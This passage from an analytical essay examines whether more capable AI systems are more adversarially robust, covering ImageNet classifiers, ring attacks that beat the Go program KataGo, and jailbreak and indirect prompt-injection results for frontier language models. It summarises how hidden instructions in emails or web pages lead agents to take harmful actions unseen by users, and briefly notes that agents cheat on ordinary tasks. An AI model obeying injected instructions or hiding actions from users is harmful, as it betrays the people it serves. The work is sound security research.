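The result for ImageNet-A is less surprising given that its creators downloaded many labelled photographs and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. When Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet, the curve bent sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Less accurate models did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Above that accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brought a gain of at least 8% on ImageNet-A.

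The filter targeted one network, and better networks do not share all its mistakes. Something similar happened with SWAG, a language test built by filtering out questions that existing models found easy. The best model scored 59% when the test appeared, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later BERT, a new language model, reached 86%. For models developed after the filtering, such a test is just hard, so the most capable models can be expected to do best.

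### How much 26 models can show

The language correlations are much less certain than three decimal places suggest. For a rank correlation $r$ across $n$ models, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}\right)$$

With 26 models, any coefficient between about −0.40 and 0.40 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table gives the intervals for chat models and the coefficients for 27 base models, which were trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants.

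| Test | Chat models | Approximate 95% interval | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.815 | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.745 |
| Human jailbreaks | −0.314 | −0.63 to 0.10 | −0.792 |
| TAP | −0.428 | −0.71 to −0.04 | −0.787 |
| GCG | −0.284 | −0.61 to 0.13 | −0.615 |
| Harmful requests without an attack | −0.182 | −0.54 to 0.23 | −0.655 |

ANLI clearly differs from the jailbreak tests. But two of the three jailbreak intervals include both zero and fairly strong negative correlations, so the data can neither establish independence nor rule it out. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because the formula treats the models as unrelated, and eight of the 26 belong to the Qwen1.5 family. All 26 are open models from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o was well ahead of them in capability, so the figures may not apply to later frontier models.

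Negatively correlated measures are also dependent. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low, including negative ones, which makes sense for their purpose, since nobody can pass off a gain in capability as a gain in safety if it lowers the safety score. But with a correlation of −0.79, a base model's capability would predict its jailbreak score almost as well as a chat model's capability predicts its ANLI score, where the correlation is 0.815.

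It is also unclear what the jailbreak tests measure in base models. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.655 for harmful requests made without any attack. Base models have had little or no training to refuse, so an attack has hardly any safeguard to break. More capable base models are probably just better at following the prompt. Among chat models the correlation is much weaker, perhaps because developers differ in how thoroughly they train their models to refuse.

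### Static and computed tests

The distinction between static and computed attacks does not explain the language results. Ren and colleagues took the prompts for all three jailbreak tests from an existing benchmark, HarmBench. Even the GCG strings, which come from a gradient-based search, were not computed against each of the 26 models. ANLI and the jailbreak collections are therefore both static, yet their correlations with capability have opposite signs.

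A better explanation is how each test defines success. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the model passes by answering correctly. A model passes a jailbreak test by refusing, which takes no great ability. Results on AdvGLUE, a set of language questions with typos, paraphrases and other changes optimised to fool older models, support this explanation. AdvGLUE also rewards correct answers, and its correlation with capability was 0.655. The correlation was 0.617 for the same kinds of question without the changes, so the attacks did not weaken it.

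This leaves PGD on ImageNet as the only test in the comparison that was computed separately for each model. Its coefficient is negative with some confidence, with an interval of roughly −0.61 to −0.18. But Ren and colleagues used 63 standard classifiers for ImageNet-A and 63 adversarially trained ones for PGD, so the difference between the two coefficients (0.979 for ImageNet-A and −0.418 for PGD) could come from the models as well as from the test.

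### Classifiers with very different training budgets

Most of the adversarially trained classifiers came from Salman and colleagues, who trained the same networks repeatedly with different perturbation budgets. Of the 63, 51 are versions of four ResNet designs. Their budgets range from 0.01 to 5 in Euclidean length, or from 0.5/255 to 8/255 for each brightness value.

Sixteen of the 63 networks were trained with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 or less. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, a change of length 0.1 moves each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step (1/255), whereas the PGD test allowed changes of up to eight brightness steps. These sixteen networks are close to standard models, with high clean accuracy and almost no protection at 8/255. Others in the set are more robust but have much lower clean accuracy as a result. A negative correlation across the set therefore largely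 reflects the choice of training budget, which trades accuracy for robustness much as the trade-off parameter in TRADES does.

Four ImageNet classifiers listed by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* show the opposite pattern. All four were trained against changes of up to 4/255, and their robust accuracies come from AutoAttack with the same limit.

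| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% | 59% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% | 76% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | 78% |

From the top row to the bottom, clean accuracy rises by 8.7 points and robust accuracy by 20.1. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, but this limit does not explain the pattern, because the last column rises too.

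The comparison covers only four models, which Reznik and colleagues chose for their high robustness. The ResNet also had a shorter and simpler training schedule than the other three, which may have lowered both of its scores. With only 1,000 test images, the small difference between the last two models could be due to chance. Still, the comparison shows that among models with the same protection, the more accurate ones can also be more robust.

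### How pooling changes the sign

Both patterns can be true at once. Here is an invented example with three network designs, each trained with a small and a large budget:

| Design | Small budget: clean / robust | Large budget: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72% / 5% | 58% / 30% |
| B | 76% / 8% | 62% / 34% |
| C | 80% / 11% | 66% / 38% |

Within each column, a more accurate design is always more robust, so the rank correlation is 1. Across all six models it is −0.54. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It follows from the way covariance, the quantity whose sign decides the sign of an ordinary correlation, splits into two parts:

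$$\text{total covariance}=\text{average covariance within budgets}+\text{covariance between budget averages}$$

In the example, with accuracies in percentage points, the first part is +9.3 and the second is −91, for a total of about −82. The first part is positive because better designs improve both scores, and the second is negative because a larger budget raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Adding designs at one budget raises the total, and adding budgets for one design lowers it. With the right mixture the total is zero, and a researcher could report that accuracy and robustness are uncorrelated even though they are closely related within every budget.

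This probably explains much of why Ren and colleagues disagree with Hesse and colleagues, who also tested ImageNet models with PGD at 8/255 but found a positive correlation. The 326 models Hesse and colleagues tested differ mainly in design, data and ordinary training. In their matched comparison of adversarial training, accuracy fell and robustness rose, which shows the negative part of the formula on its own. They also measure robustness differently, dividing by clean accuracy.

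Pooling models can also hide a change of direction in other tests. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares how well 56 ImageNet models detect images unlike anything in their training data. Up to the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, more accurate models did better (rank correlation 0.38). Above that point the correlation was −0.08, but a single coefficient for all the models did not show the change.

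One remedy is to remove the third factor's influence before calculating the correlation, as *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does for language models. Models that do well on familiar data tend to do well on all unfamiliar data, so the study subtracts the part of each unfamiliar-data score that familiar-data performance predicts, much as effective robustness does, and correlates what remains. For the classifiers in *Safetywashing*, the factor to remove would be the training budget. The four models with a budget of 4/255 suggest that the correlation would then turn positive, but it would take many more designs at each budget to be confident of that.

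## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the 2019 argument, Go was an example of a game in which machines had already caught up with people. By 2022 the best programs were far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe an attacking program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, when KataGo ran at a clearly superhuman setting. A novice can beat the attacking program.

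Go is a cleaner test than image classification. A single number, the Elo rating, measures playing strength. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected win rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

In Go, an attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player, so there is no perturbation budget to dispute. The rules also determine the winner, whereas with an altered photograph someone may have to judge whether it still shows the same object. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go has no built-in trade-off between strength and robustness, since a perfect player would maximize both.

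### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, adding one position per "visit". With more than about 128 visits per move, KataGo is stronger than any human. It learned by self-play, playing copies of itself and training on the results.

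Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in a similar way, with three changes:

1. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo and not imitate it.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the weights.
3. It started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. The last opponent was the strongest network with 131,072 visits per move.

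The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Under the rules for computer Go, two passes in a row end the game, and stones that human players would agree to remove still count. KataGo had trained under these rules, but such a win looks like a technicality, so Wang and colleagues blocked KataGo from passing early. This stopped the attack completely. They then trained a second attacker, and it exposed a more serious weakness using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

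### Groups that form a ring

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The second attacker sets up a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves for most of this time, but it typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the very last move.

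David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that as information travels around the ring inside the network, the network counts the same liberties several times and so rates the group as very safe. Tseng and colleagues found an especially clear case in their own Go network. In a small-board position that Black was winning, the network gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

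KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but this clearly did not make it robust. With 4,096 visits, it has an estimated rating of about 5,120. The highest human rating on the same scale was 3,877 in 2024, and a player with that rating would be expected to win about one game in 1,300 against KataGo. The attacker won 973 out of 1,000. By the Elo formula, that result implies a rating of around 5,750, but in more than 2,300 games on a public Go server the attacker ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

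People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Both rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

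The comparison favours people in one respect. KataGo's weights were fixed, so it could not learn from a defeat, whereas a person who had lost a ring of stones would probably watch for the same threat in later games.

### What self-play leaves out

Rings are rare in ordinary games, so self-play gives a program little reason to learn about them. Let $q$ be the share of games that depend on judging a ring correctly. The program's win rate is then

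$$(1-q)\,w_{\text{ordinary}}+q\,w_{\text{ring}}$$

where $w_{\text{ordinary}}$ and $w_{\text{ring}}$ are its win rates in the two kinds of game. Suppose that $q$ is one in 10,000 against an equally strong opponent. Even if the program went from losing all the ring games to winning them all, its overall win rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, or about 0.07 Elo. But an attacker who can produce a ring in every game raises $q$ to nearly 1, and the same weakness then decides almost every game.

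Self-play can also reinforce the error. If both copies of a program rate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, so the ring survives and the result seems to confirm the rating. In theory, idealised self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo had not reached one after about 57 million games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration, but they did not test this by training a program in another way.

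Further self-play can make the problem worse. Tseng and colleagues trained two networks from scratch, and as the networks became stronger, they lost more often to fixed ring attackers. This doesn't show that weak programs are more robust in general, because the attackers had trained against strong ones. In the earlier experiments, an early KataGo network lost often to the attacker at the start of the attacker's training, but less often once the attacker had specialised in stronger opponents.

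### Deeper search

Search is KataGo's counterpart to the extra reasoning that some language models do before they answer. It reduced the attacker's win rate, but slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

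Wang and colleagues also let KataGo search longer in ten positions where it had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those games were against an older attacker. Against the final attacker, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself, compared with 6.4 against the older one. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

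### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began running 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. This training lowered its win rate against the old, undefended KataGo from 97% to 56%.

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later KataGo networks with this kind of defence, then tried two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which a new attacker and a new defender took turns to train against each other. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New ring attackers beat all of these networks, even with 65,536 visits per move:

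| Defended network | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 network was trained more on rings than the December one but lost more often, probably because it faced a better attacker. That attacker also won 35% of its games against the December network, more than the attacker trained specifically to beat that network. Each win rate is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, just as an attack on an image classifier gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

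The nine rounds of adversarial training gave the final defender some protection. It beat all the attackers it had trained against, usually losing only a few percent of games. But a separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender to resist them. A less compute-intensive search for weaknesses might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, that needs neither gradients nor a trained attacker.

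This defence reduced playing strength only slightly. At 4,096 visits, the final defender was 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66% of their games. The defender was still more than 1,100 points above the best human. KataGo's own networks kept getting stronger while a small share of their games started from rings. Resistance to known attacks was therefore *separately improvable* with little loss of strength, but neither method made the program reliably resistant to new ones.

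The transformer had the same weakness, which counts against the popular explanation that convolutions are to blame. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones, and a commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post by the research team, also suspected convolutions. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The 467% in the table overstates the compute needed for the attack because it includes training that original attacker. Adapting it took about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. The transformer had only 16 layers, so a much deeper one might do better.

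### One blind spot or many?

All four attackers in the table win by capturing a ring, so one could argue that Go programs have a single bug that someone will eventually fix. Developers have fixed other bugs. Go networks used to misread ladders, which are long chases across the board that beginners learn early. KataGo avoids this by using hand-written code to work out ladders and pass the answer to the network. Similar code might work for rings.

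Go programs have other weaknesses besides rings. Against the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but far fewer with deeper search. After Wu added such positions to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games. The transformer lost one of its three games against professionals after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem until developers added positions from that opening by hand.

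At high visit counts, however, only the ring attacks kept winning. This suggests one deep weakness and several shallower ones. It doesn't establish that every superhuman system has such a weakness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

The repeated ring attacks varied in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person would see these as the same trick, and someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop them all. KataGo's networks learned to handle the versions in their training data and then failed against the next one. They seem to have learned particular shapes rather than the general idea a person would learn. Their playing strength did not reveal this difference in generalisation, which supports the view that robustness measures a different property.

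The results may differ for the newest networks. KataGo's developers released the first network of a larger design in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because that would have required changes to their software. In December 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still cited the original win rate of over 97%.

Greater strength must eventually bring robustness, since a perfect player has no weakness to exploit. Small boards may already show this. KataGo plays almost perfectly on 8 × 8 boards, and neither the ring attacks nor the gift attack worked on boards smaller than 11 × 11, although the attackers had trained much less on those sizes. The early-passing trick, however, worked on every board size against KataGo without search. On the full 19 × 19 board, KataGo was still vulnerable despite being more than 1,000 Elo points stronger than the best human.

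## Frontier language models under attack

Companies train the language models behind chatbots to follow instructions but refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, can also be used to attack the user through indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read while it works, such as an email or a web page. If the attack succeeds, the agent follows those instructions with whatever access the user has given it.

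Neither attack has a perturbation budget. The threat model limits which text the attacker controls, but not what they write in it. Both attacks still broadly fit the definition of an adversarial example, because the right response stays the same. An agent asked to summarise emails should do only that, whatever the emails contain, and a model that should refuse a request for a weapon should refuse it however the user words it. But there is less agreement about the right response than about what a photograph of a panda shows, because each company decides what its own model should refuse.

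### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on 22 language models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to violate their policies in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 of the attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Gray Swan reported attack success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models.

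These rates are averages over attempts, whereas robust accuracy counts the worst case. Each of the 22 models failed repeatedly on every behaviour that the attackers targeted, so all of them would have a robust accuracy of 0%. Because that score is the same for every model, it cannot correlate with capability.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks, ran them on 19 models and compared the average success rate with each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The attacks succeeded somewhat less often on more capable models, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in robustness, while GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

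The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that capability accounted for 9.7% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), a correlation of about 0.31 in magnitude. The Institute, a government body, had co-written the competition study and used its data for the report, so this figure makes that study's finding more precise but is not independent evidence for it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports new data from Gray Swan's next large competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models with indirect prompt injections. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staff of several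 companies with models in the test co-wrote the study, but the participants did not know which model they were attacking.

The correlation between GPQA score and attack success rate was −0.31, almost the same size as in 2025 and not statistically significant with 13 models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its capability.

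The link between capability and robustness looked stronger within a model family, where the training recipe is presumably similar. Attacks succeeded in 1.3% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 (the smallest of three related models), 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5% against Opus 4.5 (the most capable). Similarly, among ImageNet classifiers trained with the same perturbation budget, more accurate designs were also more robust. But three models are very little evidence, and Anthropic may have put more safety work into the largest.

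### What a success rate per attempt leaves out

If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker with $k$ attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attacker who makes 100 attempts is practically certain to succeed at least once if the success rate per attempt is 8.5%, and has a 39% chance if it is 0.5%. A seventeenfold difference per attempt can therefore shrink to a factor of two or three over 100 attempts.

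However, attempts are not all alike. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or 324 per scenario if spread evenly. With that many attempts, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13 (35%). The failures of Opus 4.5 clustered in particular scenarios. If robust accuracy is measured by the worst case, as the share of scenarios in which a model withstands every attempt, that of Opus 4.5 would be 65%, while that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed in every scenario, would be 0%.

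Two results make it less likely that the weak correlation with capability is just noise in the attack success rates. The ranking of the models stayed largely stable throughout the competition, and the attacks transferred between models in a very orderly way. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on every model, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. Attack success rates thus seem to measure something consistent that a science test mostly misses.

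### Long tasks with hidden instructions

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested indirect prompt injection without human attackers. The benchmark has 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs or setting up software, and 56 attacks hidden in material the agent may come across during them. In 26,220 attacks on 19 models without any defence, the success rate averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

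The correlation with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. Together with the two competitions, that makes three weak correlations, all in the same direction:

| Test | Models | Correlation of capability with attack success | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition | 19 | −0.31 | −0.67 to 0.17 |
| March 2026 competition | 13 | −0.31 | −0.74 to 0.29 |
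| INFUSE | 16 | −0.28 | −0.68 to 0.25 |

The first interval assumes that the calculation covered all 19 models, and the last uses the 16 models that Nguyen and colleagues plotted. Each interval includes zero, so each result is null on its own. But the average of the three, weighted by the number of models, is −0.30, with an interval from about −0.55 to about zero. This interval is somewhat too narrow because the same companies appear in all three tests. The best reading is probably that more capable models are slightly harder to attack, though capability leaves much of the variation unexplained. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found the opposite relationship for jailbreaks of chat models.

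INFUSE also found a stronger correlation (r ≈ 0.50) between how many steps a model took to complete a task when not under attack and how many attacks it fell for. But for any one model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack than shorter ones (r ≈ 0). The correlation therefore probably comes from other differences between the models, rather than from longer runs exposing the agent to more hidden instructions.

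Capability can even help an attacker, since an agent must be able to carry out the hidden instructions. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, more than any other model, but had an attack success rate of 26.3%. It often treated the hidden instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task. GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model, had an attack success rate of 8.4%.

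The lowest rate in the benchmark, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading for a related reason. The benchmark's spending limit cut many of this model's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warned against reading the result as robustness. An attack cannot succeed against an agent that has already stopped, just as it cannot change the output of the classifier that calls everything a cat.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

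Agents also have to cope with information that is wrong by accident. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models on 25 professional tasks, from fields such as banking and law, and on 25 tasks that involve many software tools. They altered one of four things at a time:

- the user's request
- the procedures for the task
- the record of earlier conversation
- the descriptions of the available tools

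Each alteration removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, which gives 12 kinds in all.

None of the 12 is a computed adversarial attack. A language model wrote the alterations, and nobody searched for the versions that would most reduce a particular model's performance. An attacker could plant the false information, but missing or irrelevant information is more like the result of ordinary carelessness. The test therefore measures robustness to distribution shift, as tests on blurred photographs do.

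The models lost an average of 21.8% of their score on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. Xu and colleagues compared these losses with a capability score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found a weak link that was not statistically significant. The rank correlation between capability and relative loss, calculated from their published figures, is about −0.30 for the professional tasks and −0.36 for the software tasks.

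These correlations are about as weak as those for injection attacks. This is a little surprising, because for image classifiers, accuracy predicted performance on new photographs far better than performance under attack. With ten models, though, the figures are too uncertain to show that language models differ in this respect. The measures also differ, since relative loss already accounts for how well a model does without alterations.

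DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the capability score, but Pro lost 4.4% on the professional tasks and Flash lost 46.6%. Pro may have had an advantage, because Xu and colleagues used it to choose which kind of alteration to make. The ten models' rankings on the two sets of tasks were also almost independent, so coping with faulty information does not look like a single property.

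Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed only because someone had altered its instructions or sources. In 27 of them, the model never flagged a possible problem, and it did not raise the possibility of tampering in any of the 30.

### The spread in 2026

Newer models have since replaced those tested in the competitions. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains. Two of the co-authors, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, had worked on the attacks against KataGo.

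They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random and another 500 with expert guidance. The costs below are their estimates for finding one universal jailbreak by random search:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
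| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Universal jailbreaks could still exist even though none of the 1,000 random combinations was one. If a share $p$ of all random combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which stays above 5% as long as $p$ is below about 0.3%. Such a share would still be at least 20 times lower than the 6.3% for Grok 4.5, so luck does not explain the difference between the companies.

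The larger limitation is that FAR.AI fixed all these attacks in advance and did not adapt them to a model's replies. Many image defences also stopped fixed attacks but then failed against attacks designed for them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore calls the test a floor and does not treat a model that passes as secure. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts adapt their attacks, had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

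Attack success rates can rise a lot when the attacker can adapt. Cisco tested 15 proprietary models and found success rates between 2.19% and 64.91% when the attacker sent a single message. When the attacker could adapt over several messages, the range was 7.89% to 88.30%. Cisco concluded that single-message tests are not a reliable substitute for multi-message tests.

Frontier models still differed widely in adversarial robustness at the end of 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the estimate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in reports published a day apart in November. The tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, but those rates do not measure adversarial robustness because no attacker is involved.

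A model can get a perfect score on any jailbreak test by refusing everything. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, addresses this by measuring how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common attacks. Including harmless requests prevents a useless model from getting the top score, just as reporting clean accuracy does for robust accuracy. But the index mixes resistance to attack with good judgment about what to refuse, so it could correlate with capability for reasons that have little to do with attacks.

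### Are newer models more robust?

Some frontier language models are becoming harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Expert time is a helpful measure when every system eventually fails, much as the amount of distortion was for image classifiers that attacks fooled nearly 100% of the time. But the comparison covers only one expert effort on each of two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas.

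Google's models also improved. Attacks in the fixed set from the March 2026 competition worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that difference arises because the set includes attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

There was less progress elsewhere. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 had none of the universal jailbreaks for biological requests that expert guidance had produced for Grok 4.3. But in each of the other four domains, it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. In INFUSE, which tested all models against the same pool of attacks, the rates for OpenAI's models rose from 16.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini, then fell to 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.4. Newer models are clearly more robust at some companies and for some kinds of request, but release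 date alone is a poor guide to a model's robustness.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Two studies from 2025 make a more positive case for scale and reasoning. Howe and colleagues found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models were not consistently more robust without safety training. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust, although each example required more compute. Attackers still gained more from extra compute than defenders did, but Howe and colleagues thought larger, adversarially trained models might eventually reverse this.

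INFUSE offers a small test of the same idea using Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models with additional training to ignore injected instructions. This training lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for the model with 8 billion parameters, and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the one with 70 billion. The larger model was no safer to begin with but gained more from the defence, as Howe and colleagues would predict, though the difference between the two defended models could be due to chance. INFUSE also used fixed attacks. In the March competition, where people could adapt their attacks, the larger Meta-SecAlign was one of a group of open models that generally did worse than the Claude and GPT families.

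In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that giving reasoning models more computing time to think before answering made many attacks succeed less often, in some cases almost never, without any adversarial training. In some important exceptions, more thinking did not bring the success rate close to zero.

The competitions provide much weaker evidence that reasoning makes models more robust. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason, was not correspondingly more robust than the Gemini models that could not. In the March 2026 competition, the fixed attacks worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. That comparison may understate the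 benefit of reasoning, because some of the attacks had been developed against the reasoning version. The two versions may also differ in other aspects of their training.

These results are compatible with those of Zaremba and colleagues, who isolated the effect of thinking time by varying it within a model. Comparisons between models also reflect differences in training. People had chosen the competition attacks because they worked, often against models that could reason, so this selection had already removed the attacks that were easiest to see through. The benefit of deeper search for KataGo was similarly limited. As the 2025 competition study argued, extra reasoning does not necessarily make a model more robust unless the model uses it to address its vulnerabilities.

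### How much of this is the developer's effort?

Any robustness a standard image classifier has is a by-product of ordinary training. Companies, by contrast, work hard to make language models resist attacks. They train the models to refuse harmful requests, add separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and fix jailbreaks as people find them. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on this effort, and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) attributes the gains in robustness to engineering investment rather than to more intelligent models. FAR.AI likewise credits the best results in its test to more than a year of investment in layered defences.

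This makes the weak correlations hard to interpret. Suppose that a model's robustness $R$ depends on its capability $C$, the developer's effort $E$ and chance:

$$R = a\,C + b\,E + \text{noise}$$

If all three quantities have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise is unrelated to the other terms, then

$$\text{corr}(C,R)=a+b\,\text{corr}(C,E)$$

A correlation of 0.31 between capability and robustness can then arise in very different ways. These invented values all produce it:

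| Effect of capability ($a$) | Effect of effort ($b$) | Correlation of capability with effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 0.31 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | −0.36 |

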